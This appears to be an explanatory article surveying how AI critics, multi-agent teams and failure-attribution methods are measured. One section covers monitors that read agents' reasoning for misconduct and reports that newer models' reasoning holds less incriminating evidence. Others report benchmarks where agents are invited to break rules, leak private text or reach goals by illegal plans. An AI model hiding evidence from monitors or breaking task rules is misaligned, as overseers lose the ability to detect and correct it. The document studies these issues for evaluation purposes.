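Developers often try to avoid shared errors by choosing a critic from a different model family. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models from five families, using a simple classifier to read each model's verdict on the same true and false claims from its internal activity. Errors were less correlated between models from different families (0.26) than between models from the same family (0.36). But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families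 (8.9% compared with 9.8%), and with another type of classifier it was higher (8.9% compared with 8.4%).

In the formula for joint misses, the models' error rates affect both terms, while correlation affects only the second. Across pairs of models, the share of false claims that both accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would usually gain more from an accurate critic than from an unrelated one. However, these models judged fixed claims, and Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may overlap more when one model checks another's writing.

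Even a different type of checker may repeat the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and another kind of automated judge made correlated errors. Both might have read the grading criteria too literally, but human raters also disagreed on some items, so some labels may have been wrong. If a label is wrong, two good checkers will appear to make the same error, so the measured correlation partly reflects the quality of the labels.

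Giving a checker different evidence may help more than changing its model. Sun and colleagues' checker normally reads stored files and other data to check whether an agent has finished a phone task. Adding a pass that looked at images improved its agreement with the correct labels more than adding another pass of the original kind did. A second check that uses the same evidence can easily miss the same error, whatever model runs it. The librarian's reviewer, for instance, would not have noticed the missing exemption for children even if it had used another company's model, because the harness never gave it her request.

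Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to find some shared errors without labels. They give both models pairs of claims that can't both be true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share at least one error, so the rate at which this happens is a lower limit on their rate of shared errors. Up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their written verdicts were false, and this method could confirm at least 11% without labels. It can't detect cases where both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, so a pair of models can score zero and still share many errors.

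### Errors in a model's own text

A critic that is a copy of the coder may also favor the coder's work. Gorbett and colleagues cite Panickssery and colleagues (2024), who found that judge models prefer text they wrote themselves. This self-preference differs from shared error because it depends on who wrote the text, not only on which mistakes a model can recognize. To measure self-preference separately, an evaluator has to compare a model's verdicts on its own work with its verdicts on other work of equal quality. Otherwise, a strong model that rightly rates its own answers highly would look biased.

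Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, held the text constant and changed only its apparent author. He inserted the same error either into the user's message or into the model's own unfinished response, then let the model continue. The metric compares how often the model reached the right answer in each case:

blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in its own text ÷ success rate with the error in the user's text)

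A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its success rate at correcting errors falls when the error appears to be its own instead of the user's. For example, a fall from 80% to 28% is a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The models could often correct the same error in a user's message, so they did not lack the necessary knowledge. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average.

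Tsui attributes this blind spot to training data that rarely contain examples of a writer correcting a mistake. The training data for reasoning models contain many more such examples, so current agents may have a smaller blind spot. Using a fresh copy of the model as the checker, as many pipelines do, should also help, because the copy receives the text as someone else's.

But the gain from a fresh copy may be small for errors that a model makes naturally. Tsui inserted most of the errors in his main test to ensure that models could correct them. When he took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The models may have lacked the knowledge to recognize the rest, and a second copy would lack it too. A blind-spot score of 65% therefore doesn't mean that a fresh copy would fix 65% of a model's remaining errors.

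### Monitors that read an agent's reasoning

Some checkers look for misconduct instead of mistakes, often by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. Evaluators test such a monitor on runs with known misconduct and on harmless runs, and measure the share of each that it flags, called the true positive rate and the false alarm rate. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* multiplies the true positive rate by the share of harmless runs that the monitor doesn't flag, and *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides code for computing this score. A monitor that flags 80% of bad runs and 10% of harmless ones gets 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, one that flags everything gets 0, and one that flags at random gets at most 0.25. The score depends on the agent as well as the monitor, because a monitor can't find evidence that the agent doesn't write down. According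 to OpenAI's report on its Astra model, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the model's written reasoning contains less incriminating information than that of earlier models. The UK AI Security Institute has found a similar trend in its own tests of new models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

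## How is teamwork among agents measured?

Evaluators can measure what a team adds the same way they measure what a critic adds, by running the same tasks with and without it. For example, they can give the librarian's request to the planner, coder and reviewer together, then to a single agent, and compare the success rates over many runs. The difference indicates whether the team is worth having, but not how well its members worked together. Two teams with the same success rate can differ in how much work they duplicate, how long their agents wait for one another and how many requirements they lose. Researchers have proposed metrics for all of these, but most require something that ordinary tasks don't include, such as a reference plan, a planted marker or a judge model's assessment.

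### One agent or several

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models and six benchmarks. In an independent team, the agents work alone and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In a decentralized team, the agents debate in rounds. A centralized team has a coordinator that assigns work and checks the results, and a hybrid team adds some direct communication between the other agents.

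Let *S* be a team's success rate and *T* the number of turns it takes, and let *S*₁ and *T*₁ be the same figures for a single agent. Then

overhead = (*T* − *T*₁) / *T*₁

efficiency = *S* / (*T* / *T*₁)

task-level error amplification = (1 − *S*) / (1 − *S*₁)

Kim and colleagues measure redundancy as the average similarity between the agents' outputs, computed from numerical representations of the texts. The table gives their averages, except for task-level error amplification, which is calculated from the success rates in the first row.

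| | Single agent | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 46.6% | 37.0% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 45.2% |
| Turns | 7.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 44.3 |
| Overhead | 0% | 58% | 263% | 285% | 515% |
| Efficiency | 0.466 | 0.234 | 0.132 | 0.120 | 0.074 |
| Redundancy | 0 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Error amplification, task level | 1 | 1.18 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
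| Error amplification, trace level | 1.0 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.1 |

On average, three of the four kinds of team did about as well as a single agent, and independent teams did worse, but results varied widely between tasks. On financial analysis, centralized teams raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, because separate agents could research company filings, news and operations at the same time. On PlanCraft, a set of crafting tasks from the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than the single agent's 56.8%, and independent teams fell to 17.0%. A single agent could make an item in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the ingredients and crafting. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, even though every agent could already see it.

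Teams also tended to help less when a single agent already did well, and Kim and colleagues put the turning point at a single-agent success rate of about 45%. Two of the six benchmarks had only 20 tasks per configuration, so lucky baseline runs may explain part of this pattern, as in the comparison of checking designs.

The last row of the table, where independent teams score 17.2, is easy to misread. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, so the score doesn't mean that the teams failed 17 times as often. Kim and colleagues estimate this trace-level figure from the tokens in the traces, and describe it as the extra work caused by coordination failures between agents. But agents in an independent team don't coordinate, and the paper reports a coordination failure rate of 0% for them, so it is unclear what their score measures.

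Redundancy has a similar problem, because the paper also defines it as the share of subtasks that more than one agent performed, and the two definitions can give quite different results. For example, two reviewers who approve different files in the same words produce similar text without duplicating any work.

Kim and colleagues also checked whether the metrics help predict success rates. A statistical model that used only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0% of the variation in results not used to fit it. Adding the coordination metrics, the single agent's success rate and interactions between factors raised this to only 37.3%. None of the coordination metrics had a statistically significant effect on its own, though a few did in combination with other factors. One reason may be that Kim and colleagues gave each kind of team a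 single value per metric and used it for all models and benchmarks. Such values can't show whether a team does better on runs where its agents duplicate less work.

### Why budgets have to match

Teams usually use more computation than single agents, which could by itself explain a gain. If a single agent has a 40% chance of solving any task, independently on each attempt, it has a 78% chance of solving it at least once in three attempts (its pass@3). A team that uses as much computation as three attempts and solves 70% of tasks beats a single attempt, but three attempts by the single agent would solve more tasks if a test suite can pick out the correct program.

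*AgentWorld* is a benchmark in which 3 to 20 agents with different skills cooperate in an online role-playing game. Teams of Gemini 3 Flash agents solved 52.0% of the tasks, while a single agent with all the roles and items solved 28.6%. Some of the teams' advantage may come from acting more often, because each agent acts once per round. The single agent took about 28 actions in an average run, whereas even a team of three would take about 79 over the teams' average of 26.4 rounds.

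Kim and colleagues tried to prevent this by capping every structure at the same total number of steps, so each member of a team got fewer steps than a single agent. They also report an equal budget of reasoning tokens, averaging 4,800 per run. However, decentralized teams succeeded slightly more often than single agents but achieved only about a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens, which implies that they used nearly three times as many tokens. The matched budget therefore seems to have excluded some tokens, possibly those in messages between agents.

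Equal budgets can put teams at a disadvantage, even though they aren't designed to favor either side. When several agents share a fixed number of steps, each may run out before it finishes its part, which could explain some of the losses on PlanCraft. The experiment tests which structure makes the best use of a given budget, not whether a team with a larger budget could do something that a single agent couldn't do with any budget. Someone who needs results quickly might prefer to match elapsed time, which would favor teams whose agents work in parallel.

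### The cost of splitting information

Some tasks reach a team with the information already divided. To measure what this division costs, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, used 32 kinds of puzzle that a model can usually solve alone. They split the facts of each puzzle into two halves, neither of which was enough, and gave them to two copies of the same model that could exchange messages. A program scored the answers from 0 to 1, and

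collaboration tax = score of one agent with all the facts − score of the pair with half the facts each

A model that scores 0.9 alone and 0.6 as a pair has a tax of 0.3, the difference between the two scores. Sun and colleagues tested 11 models, running each one 50 times on each kind of puzzle. The weakest models lost about half of their score when working as a pair, and stronger models lost less. Every model's score fell most on spatial puzzles, where a single wrong step can spoil a whole path.

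The pair could exchange messages up to 50 times, while the single agent got one answer and one chance to revise it, so a shortage of computation probably doesn't explain the loss. In failed conversations, agents more often stated facts that neither had received, didn't ask for information they lacked, answered before combining the two halves, or accepted an answer without recomputing it. Adding four instructions against these habits recovered about 38% of the loss (±14 points), so a model's tax depends partly on its prompt.

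An evaluator also cannot find a mixed pair's score by averaging the scores of the two same-model pairs. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87 and two copies of the much weaker GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.35, but one of each scored 0.73, well above the midpoint of 0.61. Pairing GPT-4.1 nano with each of two other strong models produced the same pattern.

A high tax is a reason to avoid separating information needlessly, as the librarian's harness did. It doesn't count against using a second agent in general, because the single agent in this comparison has the advantage of seeing everything. Two hospitals that aren't allowed to share patient records have to keep their information separate, so for them the single agent's score is only a theoretical upper limit.

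### When the agents are partly right

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, split data among as many as 100 agents, each of which had to report the answer for the whole dataset, such as the largest number in it. They score the agents' answers in two ways:

success rate = share of agents whose answer is exactly right

partial correctness = average quality of the agents' answers, from 0 to 1

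Under one measure, a run is successful only if every agent is right. This is much stricter than requiring a high success rate, the share of agents that are right. In one run with 100 agents, 86 gave the same answer and the other 14 gave 11 other answers between them. If the majority was right, the success rate for that run is 86%, but the team failed. The difference would hardly matter to someone who takes a vote among the agents, but it would matter a great deal if each agent used its answer to update its own copy of a database.

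On the easiest tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 had a partial correctness of 88.0% but a success rate of only 62.0%. Partial correctness on these tasks is the share of agents whose answer is close enough to the right one, so the 26-point gap consists of near misses. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to reasoning, arguing that the agents had nearly all the information but failed to combine it. The two scores can't establish this, because missing data can also cause a near miss. An agent that adds up word counts from only 98 of 100 colleagues will narrowly miss the right total even if its arithmetic is perfect. Liu and colleagues themselves found that agents submitted an answer before hearing from enough others in 37% of the runs whose logs they examined.

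To separate the cost of coordination from the difficulty of the task, Liu and colleagues also ran a single agent with all the data:

relative coordination cost = 1 − (team's success rate ÷ single agent's success rate)

Splitting the data between two GPT-OSS-120B agents lowered the success rate by 15% on the easiest tasks (from 96.7% for a single agent to 82.0%) and by 49% on the hardest (from 80.0% to 41.0%). With 100 agents, the drop on the hardest tasks was 100%. But the amount of data grew with the team, and a single agent given that much data succeeded only 10% of the time, so the 100% drop was a fall of only 10 percentage points. The drops for small teams are also uncertain, because the two-agent success rates used to calculate them average about 62% across the three levels of difficulty, while the paper's overall results list 34.4% for two agents using the same model.

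### Counting messages

Because a harness can log every message, message counts are among the cheapest metrics of teamwork. Liu and colleagues divide the total by the number of possible sender–recipient pairs:

message density = messages sent ÷ (*N* × (*N* − 1))

where *N* is the number of agents. For DeepSeek-V3.1, density fell from 2.80 with two agents to 0.14 with 100. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents interact less just when they need more coordination. However, the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the team's size. Multiplying density by *N* − 1 gives the messages per agent, which rose from 2.8 to about 14. Each agent in the large team communicated more, but with a much smaller share of its colleagues. On a task where one agent collects everyone's results, this is how an efficient team would behave.

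Even a well-chosen message count doesn't show whether the messages were useful. In *AgentWorld*, GPT-5 Mini sent 44.1 messages per task and solved 36.0% of the tasks, Gemini 3 Flash sent 11.0 and solved 52.0%, and DeepSeek R1-70B sent 7.5 and solved 20.0%. Communication mattered, since Gemini's success rate fell to 22.9% when its agents could not send messages. But when the researchers sorted 61 of Gemini's faulty messages by type, the largest group was the 23 that were out of date or redundant. For instance, one agent asked whether the sticks for a staff were ready after a teammate had already made the staff.

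### Scores for particular kinds of coordination

A more specific approach is to design tasks that each require one kind of coordination and count the errors relevant to it. *CoCoBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does this with 897 household tasks for two to four simulated robots.

| Kind of coordination | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing the work | Put away the groceries and turn off the light | min(1, *R*/*M*) |
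| Keeping to an order | Fill a cabinet, then close it | *g* × (1 − *v*/*n*) |
| Sharing a tool | Slice several foods with one knife | (1 − *c*/*a*) × min(1, *R*/*L*) |
| Handing things over | Pass objects along by way of a side table | 1 − min(1, (*o* + *w*)/*h*) |

*R* is the length of a reference plan, *M* is the time the team took, and *L* is the number of actions it carried out. In the second row, *v* is the number of violations among *n* actions whose order matters, and *g* is 1 if the team made no forbidden moves and 0.5 otherwise. In the third row, *c* is the number of collisions in *a* attempts to get the tool. In the fourth row, *h* is the number of successful handovers, *o* is the number of times the table overflowed, and *w* is the number of times an agent waited at an empty table.

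In one published trace, two agents have to slice a potato and an apple with a single knife. Agent 1 has the knife when agent 2 needs it. Agent 1 drops it at step 12, and agent 2 picks it up at step 13 and slices the apple at step 14. Chen and colleagues don't give a score for this run, but if the reference plan had 12 steps and the agents made two attempts to get the knife without a collision, the score would be (1 − 0/2) × 12/14, or 0.86. If agent 2 had also reached for the knife while agent 1 was holding it, adding one collision and one step, the score would drop to (1 − 1/3) × 12/15, or 0.53.

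The scores show strengths that the overall success rate does not. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate of the 11 models, at 84.8%, and scored 1.00 for sharing a tool and 0.99 for handing things over, but only 0.63 for dividing the work. Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded on 24.6% of all tasks but had the best score for dividing the work, at 0.91. Chen and colleagues also recorded whether the agents followed the task's rules. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached the goal in 63.1% of its runs but followed a legal plan in only 47.2%, so it reached the goal while breaking a rule in at least 15.9% of its runs.

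A team can also get a good score by doing very little. Cosmos3-Nano-16B completed 1.7% of the knife tasks but scored 0.86 for sharing the knife. Agents that rarely reach for a knife have few chances to collide over it, and a run that ends early can't be longer than the reference plan. In *Coordination Matters*, a study of agents that learn by trial and error, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) count how often two agents choose the same job. They warn that a low count may reflect either good coordination or inactivity, so they read the counts together with the results. The counts do add information, because the study found teams with nearly identical results that differed substantially in how they coordinated.

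Most of the CoCoBench results above also aren't about teamwork in the usual sense. In the main experiment, one model saw what every robot saw and chose all their actions. GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect score for sharing a knife thus indicates that it can plan for several robots at once, which is easier than coordinating with other agents. When Chen and colleagues gave each robot its own copy of the model, the average success rate of four models fell from 48.0% to 36.7%, or to 39.6% if the copies could send messages.

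Two of the four formulas need a reference plan. Chen and colleagues wrote 12 templates by hand and fitted them to the 897 tasks. They checked that the plans for dividing the work were the shortest possible but did not check the others, so a team that scores 1 for sharing a tool may still have wasted steps. Nobody can write a reference plan for open-ended work. A developer could split the librarian's program into three parts, five parts or none, and a planner that sensibly combined two parts would lose points if the reference kept them separate.

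### Which actions contributed to success?

*AgentWorld* avoids the need for a plan by starting from the result and working backwards. Its metric, causal collaboration effectiveness, is

contribution score = actions that contributed to success ÷ all actions by all agents

and is 0 for a failed run. In one task, a lumberjack, a woodworker and a wizard have to produce a magic staff, which takes five sticks and a bead. A judge model first picks out the action that achieved the goal, in this case crafting the staff. It then goes back through the run one round at a time and marks every action that helped make an already marked action possible. Crafting the staff required sticks, making sticks required logs, and the woodworker had logs because the lumberjack handed them over. In the published example, 12 of the team's 27 actions contributed, for a score of 44%. Applying the same ratio to one agent's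 actions shows how much of that agent's effort was useful.

Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average, at 0.320, but that average includes a zero for each of the 48% of runs that failed. In successful runs, about 61% of its actions contributed, so the paper's conclusion that less than a third of its actions contributed to success is misleading. Claude Haiku 4.5 came second in the overall average, at 0.294, but first in successful runs alone, at 65%. The overall average mostly tracks the success rate, so an evaluator who wants to know how efficiently a team works should look at successful runs separately. Even that comparison is imperfect, because each model succeeded on a different set of tasks.

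The score depends on the judge model's assessment of what enabled what. One human annotator agreed with the judge, GPT-4.1, on 69 of 84 actions. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5's average fell from 0.294 to 0.241, a change twice as large as the original gap between Haiku and Gemini. The four models ranked in the same order under all three judges tested, so rough rankings seem fairly reliable, but small differences between teams are not.

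The judge has instructions to include any action that was even somewhat helpful. The paper's rationale is that a wrongly included action raises the count by only one. But the judge also looks for whatever enabled that action, so one mistake can lead to a chain of others.

The judge also reads only the trace and never reruns the game with an action left out. If two agents each bring the last log that the woodworker needs, the judge may credit both, although either would have been enough. Healing supplies that nobody needed count as wasted effort, even if carrying them was sensible. Rerunning the task without an action would test its effect more directly, but each action would need many repetitions because results vary between runs.

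### Does a requirement survive being passed on?

The librarian's program failed because one of her rules was lost between two agents. To measure such losses, an evaluator can plant material in the team's work and track where it ends up. *AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) uses four kinds of planted material and 900 tasks in software and data engineering. The table gives the results for two of the four models tested.

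| Planted material | Metric | Qwen-3.5-35B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule for one agent, then messages inviting it to break the rule | Share of its turns that break the rule | 0.9% | 10.1% |
| A marker that agents should pass on word for word | Deepest layer of the team that the marker reaches ÷ number of layers | 94.0% | 62.6% |
| A false statement in one agent's instructions | Share of later responses that rely on it | 20.7% | 40.3% |
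| Private text from an earlier task | Share of it that reappears in the next task | 4.7% | 4.9% |

A higher percentage is better for the marker but worse for the other measures. No model did best on every measure. GPT-4.1 mini did better than Qwen on false statements (17.7%) and private text (2.6%), but its markers got only 80.3% of the way through the team on average.

How far a marker gets depends heavily on how the agents are connected. With GPT-4.1 mini, almost all markers survived when agents could reach each other directly, but the score was only 50% when several agents reported to one that had to merge their work. Across the four models, a marker was 1.6 to 5 times as likely to be lost at a step in this merging structure as at a step in a simple chain. Mazumder and colleagues found in the traces that the merging agent often dropped details that only one source had mentioned. If the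 librarian's team had two planners and only one passed on the exemption for children, the coder might well leave it out.

The comparison between structures is imperfect because Mazumder and colleagues wrote each task for a particular structure. They balanced the subject areas and levels of complexity, but a merging task may still differ from a chain task in other ways. The marker test checks for an exact string, such as the name of a data source, so it would record a loss if an agent expressed the same requirement in other words. It works well for identifiers but less well for rules like the librarian's, which a coder could implement perfectly without using the word "exempt". Some losses may also be correct decisions, because an agent that receives two conflicting instructions has to discard one of them.

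### Combining the scores

A single score for teamwork is appealing because there are so many metrics. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) mentions one such proposal, the Component Synergy Score of Raza and colleagues. Anyone who builds a composite score has to decide which metrics to include, how to put them on a common scale and how much weight to give each. Mazumder and colleagues deliberately don't combine their four metrics, and their results show how much these decisions matter. The models rank as follows, where 1 is best.

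| | Keeping rules | Passing on markers | Resisting false statements | Protecting private text | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-35B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

With equal weights, Qwen comes first. A hospital might reasonably count private text twice, which would put GPT-4.1 mini ahead with a rank total of 9 to Qwen's 10. But if the hospital averaged the percentages instead of the ranks, Qwen would come first even with the double weight, because it leads by 13.7 points on markers and trails by only 2.1 on private text. GPT-4.1 mini's lead on private text could also be due to chance, since none of the differences in private text was statistically significant after Mazumder and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons.

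Some of the scores described above already depend on such decisions. In CoCoBench, a team that makes one forbidden move but otherwise follows the right order scores 0.5 because Chen and colleagues set the penalty at one half. *AgentWorld* counts a failed run as 0, even if the agents completed most of the task. Both choices are defensible, but so are other values, which would change teams' scores even if the teams behaved the same way.

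### Safety as a property of the team

Two of Mazumder and colleagues' metrics, the spread of false statements and the leaking of private text, concern safety, and team structure matters here too. Teams of GPT-4.1 mini agents leaked 6.2% of the planted private text when the work branched out from one agent to several, but none when the agents worked in a chain. Both teams used the same model, so testing the model alone could not have predicted the difference, though the tasks also differed. Team structure had a statistically significant effect on leaks for all four models, but on false statements only for Llama 3.1 8B.

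A team can also lose a safeguard even when each agent does a reasonable job. In an example from Mazumder and colleagues, a configuration manager tells a deployment engineer to use a verified software image. A security auditor, working from different information, specifies another image. The engineer merges the two reports into a complete and valid deployment file, which passes every check on the outcome but doesn't contain the verified image. Testing the three agents separately would probably reveal nothing wrong with any of them.

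## Which agent and which step caused a failure?

A developer whose team of agents has lost a requirement wants to know where to make a change. Failure attribution is meant to show this by naming the responsible agent and step (one agent's turn). Evaluators test attribution methods on the traces of failed runs that people have already diagnosed, and compute

agent-level accuracy = failed runs where the method names the labeled agent ÷ all failed runs

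step-level accuracy = failed runs where the method names the labeled step ÷ all failed runs

Finding the step that caused a failure is harder than finding the agent, because three agents may take a hundred steps between them. Agent and step are scored separately, so a method that names the right agent but the wrong step gets credit only for the agent.

### A catalogue of failure types

Some researchers classify failures without identifying which agent or step caused them. The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, lists 14 types of failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, report that the types came from 150 traces. The full labeled collection has 1,642 traces from seven frameworks for building multi-agent systems, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026).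 *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes three families of failure types, and *LumiMAS* (2025) and *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) name many of the types in those families.

| Family | Examples |
|---|---|
| System design | An agent breaks a rule of the task; nobody has defined when the team should stop |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent withholds information, ignores a colleague's input or doesn't ask about an ambiguity |
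| Verification | The team stops too early, or a check approves wrong work |

The catalogue gives developers a common vocabulary and can suggest where a design is weak. If a third of a team's failed runs ended too early, its stopping rule is probably worth checking. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that design changes in the MAST study improved results by 9.4% and 15.6%.

But a label doesn't show that the labeled behavior caused the failure. In the librarian's run, the planner withheld information and the reviewer approved wrong work, so the run would get two labels, neither of which would show which problem to fix. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* found incorrect verification in 94% of GPT-OSS-120B's failed runs but also in 50% of its successful ones. For Gemini-3-Flash, the figures were 66% and 14%. Some of the difference between failed and successful runs is to be expected even if incorrect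 verification didn't cause the failures, because the checker has more wrong work to approve in a run that has already gone wrong.

Which failure types apply also depends on the kind of team. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that agents that work for different people and keep their information private can fail in ways that MAST doesn't cover. The types that assume a shared conversation don't apply to these agents. Because MAST labels whole runs, an evaluator also can't use it to test whether a method finds the right step.

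### Finding the agent and the step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced the first benchmark for this purpose, Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm generated 126 of the systems, and their 126 runs average about nine steps. The other 58 runs come from one hand-built system and are several times longer. Three experts spent 84 hours labeling the runs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels until they discussed them.

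Zhang and colleagues then had language models diagnose the runs by reading the whole trace at once, reading it one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing the half that contained the error. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step. On the hand-built system's runs, no method found the step more than 8.77% of the time.

These figures are low even compared with guessing. In *Where Did It All Go Wrong?*, Banerjee, Nair and Borogovac (2025) report that random guesses on the short runs would be expected to identify the correct agent 29.1% of the time and the correct step 19.1% of the time. A model that read the whole trace at once found the step in only 15.2% of those runs, even when it was given the correct answer to the task. Always naming the first step would have scored 15.9%, according to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection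 and Attribution* (2026).

Banerjee and colleagues did better by having several copies of a model analyze a condensed trace from different viewpoints and vote. They identified the correct agent about 68% of the time and the correct step 27% to 29% of the time. On the long runs, step-level accuracy rose from 28.1% to 61.4% when they accepted any answer within five steps of the label. This tolerance is generous because it covers up to 11 steps, more than the average short run contains. It also raised accuracy from 6.0% to 42.8% for the method of reading the whole trace.

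Some errors can't be located because the trace omits the evidence. Who&When records what the agents wrote but not everything they were given to read. A similar log of the librarian's run would show that the reviewer never mentioned children, but not that the harness hadn't passed her request to the reviewer. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When can't be reliably attributed from its logs.

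The TraceElephant benchmark contains 220 failed runs from three systems, with the agents' inputs as well as their outputs, and software for re-running them. A model that could search the full traces identified the right agent in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, the figures were 54% and 17%. When the method could also re-run parts of a failed run to test possible causes, accuracy rose slightly, to 66.7% for agents and 33.3% for steps.

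*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, November 2026) improved step-level accuracy by changing what the model reads. Its software selects steps by working backwards from the final result, following handoffs between agents and distinctive names and numbers that reappear. The model then reads the selected steps in detail and a short overview of the rest. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, this method found the agent in 69.6% of the Who&When runs and the step in 46.2%. The same model found the step in 28.3% of runs when it read the whole trace at once.

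| Benchmark | Method | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Best of the first methods, 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When | Several analysts and a vote, October 2025 | about 68% | 27–29% |
| Who&When | Selected steps, November 2026 | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| TraceElephant | Full traces, April 2026 | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant | Full traces and re-running, April 2026 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| LongRCA | Selected steps, November 2026 | 52.3% | 23.6% |

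On Who&When, step-level accuracy has more than tripled since the first results. Agent-level accuracy has hardly changed since October 2025 and may be approaching a ceiling. If the logs don't contain enough evidence for a fifth of the labels, even a perfect reader could get those labels right only by luck.

Better models account for some of the progress. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a plain prompt, and it found the step that caused the failure in 50.8% of the short runs and 35.7% of the long ones. Judging by the percentages, they tested only about 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so a single long run changes the long-run result by 3.6 percentage points.

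Zheng and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of small models as they processed the traces. For Qwen 7B, the classifier found the step that caused the failure in 47.6% of the short runs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. They conclude that the models' internal activity contains information about the error that is missing from their answers. But the classifier was trained on labeled runs from the same benchmark, so it could also have learned patterns in the labels, such as where in a run the experts tended to place the error.

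Errors in long runs remain difficult to locate. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs in which the labeled error comes a median of 48 steps before the end. The paper's best method found the exact step of the error in 24.1% of the runs, and Luo and colleagues later reached 23.6% with another model. LongRCA's runs are longer than Who&When's, but Luo and colleagues also gave the models the correct answer to each Who&When task and not to the LongRCA tasks.

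### One trace, two correct answers

Benchmarks also disagree about what the responsible step is. Suppose that at step 4 the librarian's coder makes up a loan period of 21 days, although the library allows 14. At step 6 the reviewer, which has the library's rules and is supposed to check the program against them, approves the program. It then charges borrowers too little.

In Who&When, an error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. When a run has several such errors, the earliest is labeled as the cause. Either a correct loan period at step 4 or a proper check at step 6 would have made this run succeed. Step 4 came first, so the coder is responsible.

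TraceElephant labels the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, given what each agent was supposed to do. The reviewer was supposed to catch such errors, so failure was not inevitable until step 6, and the reviewer is responsible. Chen and colleagues give almost the same example, in which a checking agent misses an invented fact.

A method that names the coder at step 4 is therefore entirely right under one benchmark's rule and entirely wrong under the other's. The two answers also suggest different fixes. The developer could make the coder look up facts or make the reviewer check them more carefully, and the better choice depends on each change's cost and its effect on other runs. Because the rules differ, the table's results for Who&When and TraceElephant aren't directly comparable, even where the methods are similar.

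Neither rule is easy to apply literally. TraceElephant defines failure as inevitable when every feasible continuation of the run fails. But a language model's behavior varies, and in some continuation the coder might reread the rules after the reviewer's approval and correct the program. By this definition, failure might not become inevitable until the team delivers its work. In practice, the label depends on the annotators' judgment of whose job it was to catch the error.

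The Who&When rule becomes unclear when a run contains two independent errors. Suppose the coder also miscounts the days late at step 5, and the reviewer misses that too. Zhang and colleagues imagine correcting one error and all the later actions too, so correcting step 4 saves the run. *ReCast* (2026) instead defines a decisive error by letting the system continue on its own after the correction. The coder could then repeat the miscount, and the run would still fail. If correcting only the miscount leaves the invented loan period in place, neither error is decisive.

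Other definitions can attribute a failure to more than one agent or step. *DCFA* (2026) mentions a benchmark, TRAIL, that labels all the errors in a trace, and *ASCon* (2026) allows several faulty agents, each with its own faulty steps and types of failure. Both approaches would include the coder and the reviewer. The result is more complete, but a developer with limited time still has to decide what to repair first.

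### When experts disagree

The annotators of TraceElephant worked with a written rule and still differed. Chen and colleagues report their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the level of agreement expected by chance. In the first round, when the experts worked independently, alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, so their disagreement about the step was 36% of what chance would produce. They then discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed, so the final labels don't show how much the experts had disagreed about each case.

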